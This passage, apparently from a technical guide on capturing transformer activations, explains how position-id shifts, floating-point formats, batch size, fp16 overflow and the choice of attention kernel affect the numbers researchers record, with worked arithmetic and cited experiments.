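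Zhang and colleagues tested the same shifts on three Pythia models and one SmolLM2 model, all with RoPE. As a fraction of the largest score, the largest score change in any layer was 0.0032 in fp32 and 4.4 × 10⁻¹² in float64. A real change in the computation would have remained in float64, so the fp32 difference comes from rounding. It changed at most 0.038% of the top predictions, all where the top candidates were nearly tied.

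ALiBi, the position scheme in the BLOOM models, subtracts a fixed slope *m* times the distance between the query and key from each attention score. BLOOM's code instead adds *mj*, where *j* is the key's position. For a query at position *i*, *mj* = *mi* − *m*(*i* − *j*), so the two versions differ only by *mi*, which is the same for every key and cancels in the softmax. Shifting all positions by the same amount therefore changes BLOOM's scores before the softmax but not its attention weights.

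A larger experiment by the same group tested whether these differences affect a model's answers. The group gave 33 models 3,000 short tasks each, including copying words, adding numbers and retrieving values. One condition reproduced the mistake discussed here, using left padding and including it in the position id count. Another shifted all the ids without padding. The results for a shift of 256 were as follows.

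| Position scheme | Models | Change in accuracy, fp32 | Change in accuracy, bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 12 | loss of 0.13 to 0.52 | losses remain |
| RoPE | 16 | at most 0.0003 | at most 0.022 (without Pythia 160M) |
| ALiBi | 5 | at most 0.0003 | loss of 0.007 to 0.033 |

In fp32, left padding gave the same losses for the models with learned tables and again changed accuracy by at most 0.0003 for the others. Accuracy is a coarse measure because an activation can change without affecting the answer, but the float64 scores support the same conclusion at a much finer scale.

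### Queries and keys before and after rotation

In a RoPE model, adding the same offset to every position id changes the keys captured by a hook after the rotation, but not those captured by a hook on the key projection, which runs before it. Keys read from the KV cache of a Llama model in Transformers also change, because the library stores keys after rotating them.

In the example above, the key is (1, 0) at position 0 and (−0.416, 0.909) at position 2. The relative L2 distance between them is 1.68 and their cosine similarity is −0.416, although the model computes the same output from both. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) notes that RoPE's rotations preserve length, so comparing the keys' lengths wouldn't reveal the shift. In a full key, each pair of coordinates rotates at a different rate. With 128 coordinates and a base of 10,000,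 the fastest pair turns by one radian per position and the slowest by about 0.0001. If two captures differ by an angle of Δθₙ in every pair *n*, the cause is a shift of Δ positions.

A researcher who knows Δ and which coordinates form pairs can rotate the captured keys back. Some implementations pair neighbours, and others pair each coordinate in the first half with one in the second. The number format limits the accuracy of the correction. *Leyline* (2026), which describes a system that moves stored keys to new positions, measured the error of such a rotation. In fp32, the largest error in an entry grew from 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ for a move of one position to about 1.6 × 10⁻³ for a move of 6,794. In bf16, the error was about 1% to 3% per entry, even for a move of one position. Computing the angles in fp32 doesn't remove the error from storing the keys in bf16. When the question isn't about position,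 capturing keys before rotation is simpler.

### How bf16 weakens the invariance

bf16 has eight significant bits, so it can represent every whole number up to 256 but only multiples of 16 between 2,048 and 4,096. If software converts position ids to bf16 before computing the angles, a position in that range can be off by up to 8, and the angle of the fastest-rotating pair can be off by up to 8 radians.

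*Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025) describes this fault in MegaBeam, a long-context model. In a recall test, the model kept dropping the last digit of a number, for example returning 741811 for 7418118. The developers traced the failure to computing RoPE in bf16 and fixed it by using fp32 instead. The Transformers code in *modeling llama* also forces fp32 for the RoPE angles.

Even with accurate angles, shifting both positions by the same amount can change the score, because many attention kernels take the rotated queries and keys in bf16. Rounding the vectors in the earlier example to bf16 gives a score of 0.5391 at positions 0 and 1, and 0.5400 at positions 2 and 3. The exact score is 0.5403 in both cases.

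In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in LLaMA-2-7B. They ran 50 texts of 4,096 tokens with all positions raised by 16, and compared the attention weights with those under 19 other shifts between 0 and 2,000. They summed the absolute differences in attention weight over all heads and layers, correcting for the number of queries that can attend to each key. The differences disappeared in fp32 but remained in bf16, where they were larger in the trained model than in one with random weights.

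Most of the difference came from attention to the first token, while attention to the remaining tokens stayed invariant. The difference in the first token's scores also grew as text length increased from 64 to 8,192 tokens. Heads often put much of their attention on the first token, which may explain why an error there stands out. Wang and colleagues suspect this connection but leave it to future work. Their measure is a sum over the whole model, so it can't be converted into a relative distance between residual streams.

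They also tested whether the effect matters in training. They packed several documents into each training sequence, kept the documents from attending to each other, and numbered positions either continuously through the sequence or from the beginning for each document. The two schemes are equivalent in exact arithmetic. On RULER, a benchmark for long texts, restarting the numbering for each document scored higher in 14 of 17 comparisons. The largest gain was from 70.87 to 73.34, and many differences were well below one point. Each score averages five checkpoints from the last 50 steps of a single training run, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between runs. The results suggest that restarting the numbering may help training, but they don't measure the error in captured activations.

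The answers in the 33-model experiment suggest that shifting position ids has a modest effect at inference. Among the RoPE models tested in bf16, only Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B had statistically significant changes in accuracy, at shifts of 64 or more. ALiBi models did worse, with accuracy falling by 0.28 to 0.36 at a shift of 1,024. This is probably because BLOOM computes ALiBi biases from absolute key positions. With a slope of 1/2, keys at positions 0 and 2 receive biases of 0 and 1. Keys at positions 1,024 and 1,026 should receive 512 and 513, but bf16 rounds both to 512, so the biases no longer show which key is nearer.

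Computing position ids from the mask avoids these errors when comparing padded and unpadded runs, because each token has the same angles in both. The runs can still differ in bf16. In the Gemma 4 *Bug Report*, padding text-only prompts changed at least one next-token score by about 0.5 to 0.66, even with correct ids, so a difference of that size in bf16 doesn't prove that the positions are wrong.

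### Shifts that change the computation under RoPE

Some RoPE models adjust their rotation speeds to the length of the input to handle texts longer than those in training. With the "dynamic" setting in *modeling llama*, the software recomputes the speeds when an input exceeds the longest length so far. It restores the original speeds only when an input is shorter than the original limit.

Suppose that limit is 4,096 tokens. A 5,000-token text runs with the rotation speeds for 5,000 tokens if it comes first, but with the speeds for 8,000 if an 8,000-token text comes before it, so its activations depend on the order of the files. Padding can also push a text over the limit if it counts toward the length, and one long row changes the speeds for the whole batch. These differences would remain in exact arithmetic. Models with fixed rotation speeds don't have this problem.

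The invariance also requires every token to move by the same amount. Suppose a script pads a two-token prompt on the right and then appends an answer token, so that the mask is 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. If the position ids are column numbers, the real tokens are at 0, 1 and 4, and the answer is three positions from the end of the prompt instead of one. Zhang and colleagues tested gaps like this by shifting the later part of each prompt and leaving the first part in place. A gap of 64 positions changed accuracy by up to 0.44. The change was significant in 63 of 64 combinations of model and gap for RoPE, and in 19 of 20 for ALiBi.

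Position ids can determine which tokens attend to each other. Some pipelines avoid padding by joining several texts into one row. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the software infers the boundaries between texts from the position ids unless the pipeline supplies those boundaries. Texts of three and two tokens would have the ids 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, where the return to 0 marks the start of the second text. If the ids run from 0 to 4 instead, the software can't detect the boundary, and tokens in the second text can attend to tokens in the first.

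### A test script that lists Llama

The script by raphael-sch seems to contradict the derivation for RoPE. It trains a model on the left-padded texts "This is a sentence." and "This is a much longer sentence.", and prints the training loss with either column numbers or ids that skip the padding. The notes in the script list GPT-Neo and Llama under "different loss", and OPT and BLOOM under "same loss". GPT-Neo's loss should change because it has a learned position table. According to the notes, OPT's loss stays the same because it handles padding correctly, and BLOOM's because it uses relative positions. But Llama uses RoPE, and changing the ids shifts all the real tokens in each text by the same amount, so by the derivation its loss should not change.

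Rounding is one possible explanation. The notes don't record how much the loss changed, so it could have differed only in a late decimal place. Training can also enlarge a small difference, because slightly different gradients lead to slightly different weights at the next step.

The loss may also include a prediction made at a pad. A language model's loss compares the output at each column with the token in the next column, so in the left-padded row it compares the output at the last pad with the first real token, which has a label. Position ids that skip the padding give all the pads in a row the same number, whereas column numbers give them different ones. Switching between the two changes the distances between the pads and the text, so the shift is no longer uniform across the row. In library versions that let fully masked attention rows attend to every position, this can change the output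 at the last pad, and so the loss, even in exact arithmetic. The real tokens' activations would still be the same.

Forward passes without training would separate these explanations. The researcher would remove the label of the first real token, run both sets of ids in float32 and again in float64, and compare the residual streams at the real tokens. A rounding difference should shrink by many orders of magnitude in float64, as it did in SmolLM2, which uses the Llama architecture. If the two sets of ids give the same loss after the label is removed, the prediction at the pad caused the original difference in loss.

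## Why do precision and batch size change the numbers?

Rounding differences arise because a number format cannot represent every result exactly. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a mantissa that holds its digits. More exponent bits allow larger numbers, and more mantissa bits put representable numbers closer together. When a result falls between two representable numbers, the GPU rounds it to one of them.

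### Number formats

| Format | Exponent bits | Stored mantissa bits | Largest value | Spacing at 256 | Largest relative rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00003 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.25 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |

The spacing doubles at every power of two. In bf16, it is 2 between 256 and 512 and 4 between 512 and 1,024. The relative errors in the last column, which also appear in *Online Pseudo-average Shifting Attention(PASA) for Robust Low-precision LLM Inference* (2025), are half the spacing just above 1. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which becomes 1.00012004 in fp32 but exactly 1 in both 16-bit formats.

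A run in fp32 can be less precise than the table suggests. Nvidia GPUs since the Ampere generation have a faster mode for matrix products and convolutions called TensorFloat-32 (TF32). According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), the hardware in this mode reads only the first 10 mantissa bits of each input, as many as fp16 stores. It reads 256.1 as 256, so even multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix can change its entries. By default, PyTorch leaves TF32 off for matrix products and on for convolutions. If a script turns it on for matrix products, the captured tensors still have the type fp32, and the stored file doesn't record the change.

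### The order of additions

Suppose a bf16 total is 256 and a kernel adds 0.5 to it four times. The first sum, 256.5, lies between the adjacent bf16 values 256 and 258 and rounds back to 256. Each further addition does the same, so the total stays at 256. If the kernel adds the four halves first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is exactly 258. In fp16, all the intermediate sums are representable, so both orders give 258.

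Because each result is rounded, floating-point addition is not associative, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*). In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the bf16 sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 is 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first, and 1 if 0.0027 is added last. In fp32, both orders give the same bits. Extra mantissa bits make such disagreements smaller and rarer, but the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depends on the order even in fp32.

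Horace He's September 2025 post for Thinking Machines, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives a more extreme example. He took four numbers between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 together with their negatives, so the exact sum was zero. Adding these eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results.

The residual stream is also a long sum, but the architecture makes the blocks add their outputs in the same order at every batch size. If a coordinate is 256 in bf16 and four consecutive blocks each add 0.5, rounding discards all four additions in every run. This rounding makes a bf16 capture differ from an fp32 one, but it doesn't cause differences between batch sizes.

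The loss can still mislead a researcher who compares hooks. At that coordinate, the stream captures would show 256 both before and after a block, while the capture of the block's output would show 0.5. Subtracting the two stream captures would suggest that the block had no effect there.

Differences between batch sizes come from sums inside the kernels. If a model's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, multiplying one by a matrix sums 4,096 products for each output entry, and each normalisation sums 4,096 squares. Attention also sums over tokens. The kernel determines the order of all these additions.

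According to PyTorch, kernels for 16-bit matrix products typically accumulate the sum in fp32. They then round the total to 16 bits. One bf16 step spans 65,536 fp32 steps, so rounding usually removes a change in the last few bits of the total. The change affects the output only if the total lies very close to the midpoint between two adjacent bf16 numbers. A block may then output 1.0078 at one batch size and the adjacent bf16 number, 1, at another.

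Adding the output to the residual stream can enlarge this difference. If the stream coordinate is 256, adding 1.0078 gives 258 after rounding. Adding 1 gives 257, which is halfway between two bf16 numbers and rounds to 256 under the usual rule for ties, so the difference grows from 0.0078 to 2. More often, rounding removes the difference. For example, outputs of 0.5 and 0.504 both leave the coordinate at 256. When a difference remains in one coordinate, the next layer's matrix products spread it to the others.

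### Why repeated runs agree

The Thinking Machines post argues that a common explanation for irreproducible results is wrong for the forward pass. According to that explanation, a GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add their contributions in an unpredictable order. As an example, the post quotes a passage from a paper by Yuan and colleagues, who write that thread scheduling determines the order of a sum.

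The finishing order matters only if the cores add to a shared total as they finish, an operation called an atomic add. The kernels in a typical forward pass don't need atomic adds. If there are enough rows, each core can compute complete sums by itself. With fewer rows, a kernel can split a sum of 100 numbers into five sums of 20, one per core, and combine the five results in a fixed order. In He's test, a GPU multiplied the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times and produced the same bits each time.

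The experiment by Yuan and colleagues is compatible with this. They compared 12 configurations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, and found that the generated answers varied. Changing any of these settings can alter the order in which numbers are added, even if each configuration repeats its own results exactly. The variation therefore shows that the configuration matters, but it isn't evidence about thread scheduling. The test by He covers only one matrix shape, but it isolates the question by keeping everything else fixed.

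The argument does not apply to gradients. Common versions of the backward pass of FlashAttention, a fused attention kernel, do use atomic adds, so identical runs may produce different gradients.

### What a new batch size changes

Normalisation and matrix multiplication kernels treat each token position as a row, so a prefill over four texts of 128 tokens gives them 512 rows, while a decode step over the same four texts gives them four. The software divides the work among the cores in whatever way is fast for that number of rows. Matrix products of different shapes can use different algorithms, each of which may be consistent with itself, as a reply in the PyTorch forum discussion *Inconsistency between `(A==B).all()` and `A.sum()==B.sum()`* explains.

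RMSNorm, the normalisation in most recent language models, is the simplest case. It divides each coordinate by the root mean square of the vector and multiplies it by a learned weight *w*. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}\; w_i$$

The sum contains only coordinates from one position, so the other rows don't enter it. If there are at least as many rows as cores, each core can process whole rows. Adding more rows then gives each core more rows to process, but the order of additions within a row stays the same. With four rows and 100 cores, keeping each row on one core would leave 96 cores idle, so a fast kernel may split each row's sum among several cores, which changes the order.

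The order in which the squares are added can matter even in fp32. Suppose one coordinate is 256 and the other 4,095 are 0.05. The large square is 65,536, and fp32 numbers near it are 0.0078 apart, so adding a single small square of 0.0025 to it has no effect. Adding the large square first therefore gives 65,536, while adding it last gives about 65,546. Real kernels give results between these two because each thread sums part of the row before the kernel combines the parts. The normalised vectors from the two orders differ by about 0.008%, which is much less than a bf16 step but more than a thousand times the rounding error of fp32.

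Matrix multiplication can also change the order of addition. The kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 entries has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy all the cores of a large GPU. To use more cores, a split-K kernel divides each dot product, a sum of *K* products, among several cores and then adds their partial sums. Small batches have fewer output tiles, so they are more likely to need split-K.

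A dot product of eight terms, one equal to 256 and seven equal to 0.2, can give different bf16 results depending on how the kernel splits and rounds the sum. A single core that accumulates in fp32 gets 257.4, which rounds to 258 in bf16. Two cores with four terms each get 256.6 and 0.8. If the kernel keeps these partial sums in fp32, their total is again 257.4. If it rounds them to bf16 first, 256.6 becomes 256, and adding 0.8 gives a total that rounds back to 256. By default, PyTorch allows some GPUs to round intermediate results this way for bf16 products, but it has a setting to prevent it.

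Another method, stream-K, divides the dot products differently for different output tiles, so a text's activations may depend on its place in the batch even if the batch size stays the same. According to Thinking Machines, most matrix libraries don't have this dependence on place.

Batch size can also change the numbers by changing which hardware instruction the library uses. Tensor cores, the GPU's units for fast matrix products, multiply tiles of fixed sizes, and instructions for different tile sizes may add the products in different orders. If an instruction handles 256 rows and the batch has only 32, seven-eighths of the computation is wasted, so the library may choose an instruction for smaller tiles. With a single row, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

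He demonstrates the effect with a short script. It fills one matrix of 2,048 by 4,096 entries and another of 4,096 by 4,096 with evenly spaced numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. It multiplies the first row of the first matrix by the second matrix, then multiplies the two full matrices and compares the first row of that product with the earlier result. The two rows should be equal, but their entries differed by up to 1,669.25. The script gives the same difference every time on the same system, though a different GPU or PyTorch version may change it.

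The inputs in this demonstration are artificially large, whereas a normalised activation typically has entries near 1, and their arrangement makes rounding worse. Each entry of the result is a sum of 4,096 products, some as large as a million. In the first row, the positive products come before the negative ones, so adding them in order gives a running total that rises to about a billion before falling back to 1.7 million or less. Near a billion, fp32 numbers are 64 apart, so the difference of 1,669.25 is about 26 steps. The script shows that a row's result can depend on the batch size, but the size of this difference can't be used to estimate the error in a captured activation.

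Changing the batch size doesn't always change the activations. Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in fp32 on an A100 GPU at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, and at least 99.9% of the prompt activations were bitwise identical. The kernels evidently summed values in the same order at all three sizes. Gemma-3-4B, which ran on a different GPU, did not show this invariance. Batch invariance therefore depends on the kernels and the tensor shapes, and fp32 doesn't guarantee it.

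### Padding changes the shape too

The software pads every text in a batch to the length of the longest, so that length affects how many rows the kernels receive. Eight texts padded to 128 tokens give 1,024 rows. If a 140-token text replaces one of them, the batch has 1,120 rows, and the activations of the other seven texts may round differently even if their attention masks and position ids are correct.

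The last batch of a dataset often has a different shape too. TruthfulQA, one of Khatri's datasets, has 817 questions, so batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 would each leave one question in the last batch. Sorting texts by length also changes which texts share a batch, and therefore how much padding each gets. Padding every text to a fixed length, as Khatri did, keeps the number of columns constant, but the shapes match only if the number of texts per batch also stays the same.

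### Seeds and deterministic settings

A random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers a program draws. It matters when a model samples tokens, but an ordinary forward pass at inference draws no random numbers, so the seed does not affect the captured activations.

PyTorch also has a setting that makes it avoid algorithms whose results can vary between identical runs. The setting acts on each operation separately, so it can make a matrix product with 512 rows and one with 1,024 rows each repeat exactly, but it doesn't make the two add their terms in the same order.

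All the runs in Khatri's experiment used the same seed and text order, PyTorch's deterministic algorithms and a fixed workspace for cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library. Changing the batch size still changed the bf16 activations of all three models. Removing this dependence requires batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. Thinking Machines released kernels of this kind with its post.

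Changing the software or hardware can also change the activations. PyTorch doesn't guarantee bit-identical results across releases or platforms, and a CPU and a GPU can give different results for the same input even after the researcher controls all sources of randomness.

### When a value does not fit in fp16

A value too large for a number format overflows to infinity instead of rounding to a nearby finite number. The largest finite value in fp16 is 65,504, and some residual streams contain much larger numbers.

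Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through 27 model versions for *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, using hooks to record the largest absolute values in different parts of each model. In 22 of the 24 versions in their main comparison, the overall maximum was in the residual stream. The table gives the largest value in a representative layer for seven versions, so some overall maxima may be higher. The last column follows from the numerical format.

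| Model | Largest recorded value | Fits in fp16 | Spacing of bf16 numbers there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 | yes | 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,656 | yes | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | yes | 128 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | yes | 256 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 157,696 | no | 1,024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 245,760 | no | 1,024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | no | 4,096 |

Size alone doesn't predict these values. Gemma 2 9B has a maximum of 2,992, which is lower than the 2B version's, while the 27B version's maximum is about 95 times as high as the 9B's. A successful fp16 test on one model therefore doesn't show that larger or smaller models in the same family will also work in fp16.

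bf16 can represent all seven values, though very coarsely. At 696,320, a block has to add more than 2,048 to change the coordinate at all. If two runs differ there by a single step, their maximum absolute difference is at least 4,096, however closely the other coordinates agree.

Gemma 3 normalises a block's output before adding it to the residual stream. This rescales the output to a standard size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that the overflow in Gemma 3 comes from successive normalisations in each layer, the last of which produces very large values. Khatri cites developers who attribute the overflow to large weights in the output normalisations, combined with Gemma's scaling of its embeddings. Liu, Costello and Costello report in a blog post for the company Ceramic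 that these weights grow to about 300 in Gemma's later layers.

A simplified calculation shows how weights of this size can cause an overflow. A normalised vector of 2,500 coordinates has length 50, since its mean square is 1. If almost all of that length lies in one coordinate, that coordinate is close to 50, and multiplying it by a weight of 300 gives about 15,000. If five blocks each add this amount with the same sign, that coordinate of the stream reaches about 75,000, which is too large for fp16.

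If one coordinate of a token's vector is infinite, the next normalisation computes an infinite root mean square and divides every coordinate by it. The finite coordinates become zero, and the infinite one becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN. Every entry of the following matrix product depends on that coordinate, so the token's entire query, key and value become NaN. Attention then passes the NaN to all later tokens. Owen and colleagues cite earlier findings that very large activations tend to occur at a few tokens, often at the beginning of the text. An overflow at the first token can therefore turn the activations of a whole text into NaN.

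Khatri found that when Gemma-3-4B ran in fp16, NaN values filled the output scores and every captured vector from the middle of the model onwards. The vectors after the third block were finite at all positions, so a researcher who hooked only the early layers would have seen ordinary numbers. At the end of the prompt, these early vectors still come from the intended text. At later positions, they come from tokens that the model selected from NaN scores, and Khatri discarded those activations as meaningless.

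The failure may produce no error message. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), three 12-billion-parameter models based on Gemma 3 returned NaN for all 1,444 sentence scores in fp16. A comparison with NaN counts as false, so a pipeline that didn't check for NaN would have marked every answer wrong and made the models look very poor. The study ran these models in fp32 instead. Checking captured tensors for infinite and NaN values before analysis would catch the fault.

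In September 2026, Khatri could cite no complete fix in the Transformers library. Khatri's references include two proposed changes to it. One was closed in July 2025 without being merged. The other, opened in April 2025, proposes scaling the activations and has no recorded merge. Scaling can work because RMSNorm cancels any constant factor, apart from the effect of the small constant in its denominator. For example, dividing the whole residual stream by 16 would leave the normalised vectors practically unchanged and reduce a value of 696,320 to 43,520. But a hook on the residual stream would then capture vectors one-sixteenth as long, a change that cosine similarity would not detect.

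Other software works around the problem or refuses to run. An error message in *How to run GGUF with vLLM and ROCM* shows that vLLM, a program for serving language models, rejects fp16 for Gemma 3's text model because of "numerical instability". In *Issue with vLLM Deployment of gemma-3-4b-it on Tesla T4*, a user reported getting no output from Gemma 3 4B on a Tesla T4 GPU, and a reply from Google advised against setting fp16 because Gemma was trained in bf16. That advice avoids the cause, but it is awkward to follow on a T4, whose tensor cores support fp16 but not bf16.

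Daniel and Michael Han's *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3* (2025) describes a compromise for such GPUs in their fine-tuning software, Unsloth, as does Unsloth's *Gemma 3* guide. The software stores activations between operations in bf16, computes matrix products in fp16 and normalises in fp32. This probably works because the large values accumulate in the residual stream, while most matrix products receive vectors that have just been normalised. For extraction, a plain bf16 or fp32 run is easier to interpret if the hardware allows it.

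A similar fault has appeared in the image component of Gemma 4. Bluear7878 (2026), in *Fix float16 overflow in Gemma4 vision pooler*, found that the model multiplies image features by the square root of the vector width, which takes them past the fp16 limit in the larger versions. The resulting NaN values reach the language model's output scores, though a text-only test wouldn't reveal this.

fp16 also has difficulties with very small numbers. Below about 0.00006, it gradually loses mantissa bits. On AMD's MI200 GPUs, the matrix instructions for fp16 and bf16 replace the numbers in each format's reduced-precision range with zero, according to PyTorch. This affects fp16 more often, because bf16 reaches that range only at far smaller values.

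### Where the format changes around a hook

Models often change numerical formats between operations, sometimes within a single module. RMSNorm usually converts its bf16 input to fp32, computes the mean square and converts the result back to bf16. A hook on the module captures the bf16 output, not the more precise fp32 values computed inside it.

The result also depends on when the module converts back to the input format. According to Modular's *GemmaRMSNorm* documentation, Gemma multiplies by the learned scale before converting, while ordinary RMSNorm multiplies afterwards. Suppose a normalised coordinate is 1.0035 and its scale is 3. Gemma's order gives 3.0105, which rounds to 3.0156 in bf16. In the ordinary order, 1.0035 first rounds to 1, and the product is 3. Two implementations of the same model that use different orders will produce different activations at every batch size.

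PyTorch's autocast selects a format for each operation, typically 16 bits for matrix products and fp32 for numerically sensitive operations. If the model's weights are in fp32 and autocast uses bf16, a hook on a linear layer returns bf16, but the residual stream can remain in fp32 because PyTorch converts each block's bf16 output to fp32 when adding it to the stream. A stream coordinate of 256 then becomes 256.5 after a block adds 0.5, whereas it stays at 256 in a model loaded entirely in bf16. Researchers may describe both as bf16 runs, although their residual streams have different precision.

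LayerCast, a system from Yuan and colleagues, uses the opposite arrangement. It stores the weights in bf16 to save memory but performs all computations in fp32, so its activations have fp32 precision. A description of an extraction run should therefore give the format of the weights, of the computation and of the stored activations.

Higher precision doesn't always bring an activation closer to the reference implementation. In *Gemma 4*, pwilkin (2026) compared the model's results in Transformers, which computed in bf16, with those in llama.cpp, an inference program that converted values to fp32. The normalised mean squared error was about 0.01, whereas pwilkin usually gets below 0.0001. The square roots of these errors give relative L2 distances of about 0.1 and below 0.01. pwilkin traced most of the discrepancy to the difference in formats, which was especially visible in the scaling of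 the input.

Rounding such a scale factor can cause a systematic error. With vectors of 3,072 coordinates, for example, the square root of the width is 55.426, which bf16 rounds to 55.5. Every embedding is then 0.13% longer than in fp32, whatever the text, so averaging over many texts won't remove the difference. This error is much smaller than the discrepancy pwilkin measured, so either later layers must amplify it or other differences must contribute. The evidence comes from one developer's draft, and the two programs may also differ in other ways.

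Saving the activations can change them again. Converting bf16 to fp32 is exact, and Khatri stored all activations this way. But the conversion can't restore digits that bf16 lost, so an fp32 file may contain values with only bf16 precision. Such a file is easy to recognise because the last 16 bits of every entry are zero.

Converting from bf16 to fp16 is exact for most ordinary activations, since fp16 has more mantissa bits. But the largest bf16 number that fits in fp16 is 65,280, and the next one, 65,536, becomes infinite. A model can therefore run correctly in bf16 and still have infinite values in its saved activations if the script saves them in fp16. Converting fp32 activations to a 16-bit format can round two slightly different values to the same number, which raises the share of bitwise-identical rows even though the runs themselves are no closer.

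Computing a distance also requires enough numeric range. If a script squares fp16 values without converting them first, the square of any entry of 256 or more overflows, because 256² is 65,536 and the largest fp16 value is 65,504. In a similar fp32 example from PyTorch, the length of a vector with two entries of 10²⁰ comes out as infinite because the squares don't fit in fp32, although the true length, about 1.4 × 10²⁰, does. Converting 16-bit activations to fp32 before computing their lengths and distances avoids overflow for the values in the table above.

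## What does the choice of attention kernel change?

Switching the attention kernel can also change a captured activation. Exact kernels evaluate the same formula, so most changes come from rounding. But some kernels lack a feature that the model uses or interpret the mask differently, and the model then computes a different function of the text.

### What each implementation stores

Eager attention multiplies the queries by the keys and stores the full table of scores. It then applies the softmax, stores the resulting table of weights, and multiplies the weights by the values. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev et al., 2026) notes that the weights of one 32-head layer take up about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000.

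FlashAttention stores neither table. The original version (*FlashAttention*, 2022) loads blocks of keys and values into the GPU's small on-chip memory and performs all the attention steps in one kernel. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) kept this method and divided the work among the GPU's cores more efficiently. Memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, and neither version approximates the attention formula. Besides the output, the kernel keeps the log-sum-exp (the logarithm of the softmax denominator), which is one fp32 number per query and head.

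PyTorch's scaled-dot-product attention (SDPA) function chooses among four kernels: a plain "math" version, FlashAttention, a memory-efficient kernel and one from Nvidia's cuDNN library. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, SDPA is the default in Transformers and selects the fastest kernel on Nvidia GPUs. The setting "sdpa" in a configuration file therefore doesn't identify which kernel ran, although a researcher can force a particular one. FlashAttention accepts only 16-bit formats, so switching a model from bf16 to fp32 may change the kernel as well as the precision.

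The table shows where a bf16 model rounds. The eager column follows the usual path in Transformers. The other column follows FlashAttention-3, a version of FlashAttention for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the number formats FlashAttention-3 uses.

| Step | Eager attention | FlashAttention-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | accumulates in fp32, then rounds to bf16 | accumulates in fp32 and doesn't round to bf16 |
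| Softmax | computes in fp32, then rounds the weights to bf16 | keeps the running maximum and denominator in fp32 |
| Product with the values | multiplies the rounded weights, accumulates in fp32 | rounds the exponentials to bf16, accumulates in fp32 |
| Division by the denominator | before the product | after the last tile |
| Output | rounds to bf16 | rounds to bf16 |

### The softmax, one tile at a time

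An ordinary softmax needs all of a query's scores before it can compute the denominator. FlashAttention sees only one tile of keys at a time, so for each query it carries a running maximum *m*, a running denominator ℓ and an output *O* that it hasn't yet divided by the denominator. When a new tile *J* arrives with scores *s*ⱼ and values *v*ⱼ, the kernel computes

$$m' = \max\left(m, \max_{j \in J} s_j\right), \qquad a = e^{m - m'}$$

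$$\ell' = a\,\ell + \sum_{j \in J} e^{s_j - m'}, \qquad O' = a\,O + \sum_{j \in J} e^{s_j - m'} v_j$$

Subtracting the maximum keeps every exponential at or below 1, so none can overflow. If the new tile raises the maximum, the factor *a* rescales the old sums to match. After the last tile, the kernel divides *O* by ℓ.

Suppose a query has scores of 1 and 3 in the first tile and 2 and 5 in the second. For simplicity, let the values be single numbers, 0 and 1 in the first tile and 1 and 2 in the second.

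| | After scores 1 and 3 | After scores 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Running maximum | 3 | 5 |
| Rescaling factor | none | e³⁻⁵ = 0.1353 |
| Running denominator | e⁻² + 1 = 1.1353 | 0.1353 × 1.1353 + e⁻³ + 1 = 1.2034 |
| Output before division | 0.1353 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.1353 × 1 + 0.0498 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.1851 |

The final output is 2.1851/1.2034 = 1.8157. The direct method subtracts 5 from all four scores at once and gets the same denominator, e⁻⁴ + e⁻² + e⁻³ + 1 = 1.2034. The denominators match because rescaling turns the first tile's e¹⁻³ into e¹⁻³ × e³⁻⁵ = e¹⁻⁵, the term in the direct sum.

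In bf16, eager attention and FlashAttention give different outputs for the same example. Eager attention divides first, which gives weights of 0.0152, 0.1125, 0.0414 and 0.8310. After rounding to bf16, they add up to 1.0008 instead of 1. The weighted sum of the values is then 1.8176, which rounds to 1.8203. FlashAttention instead rounds the exponentials and divides by the fp32 denominator at the end. The result is 1.8157, which rounds to 1.8125. The two outputs are adjacent bf16 numbers, and the correct result lies between them, closer to 1.8125.

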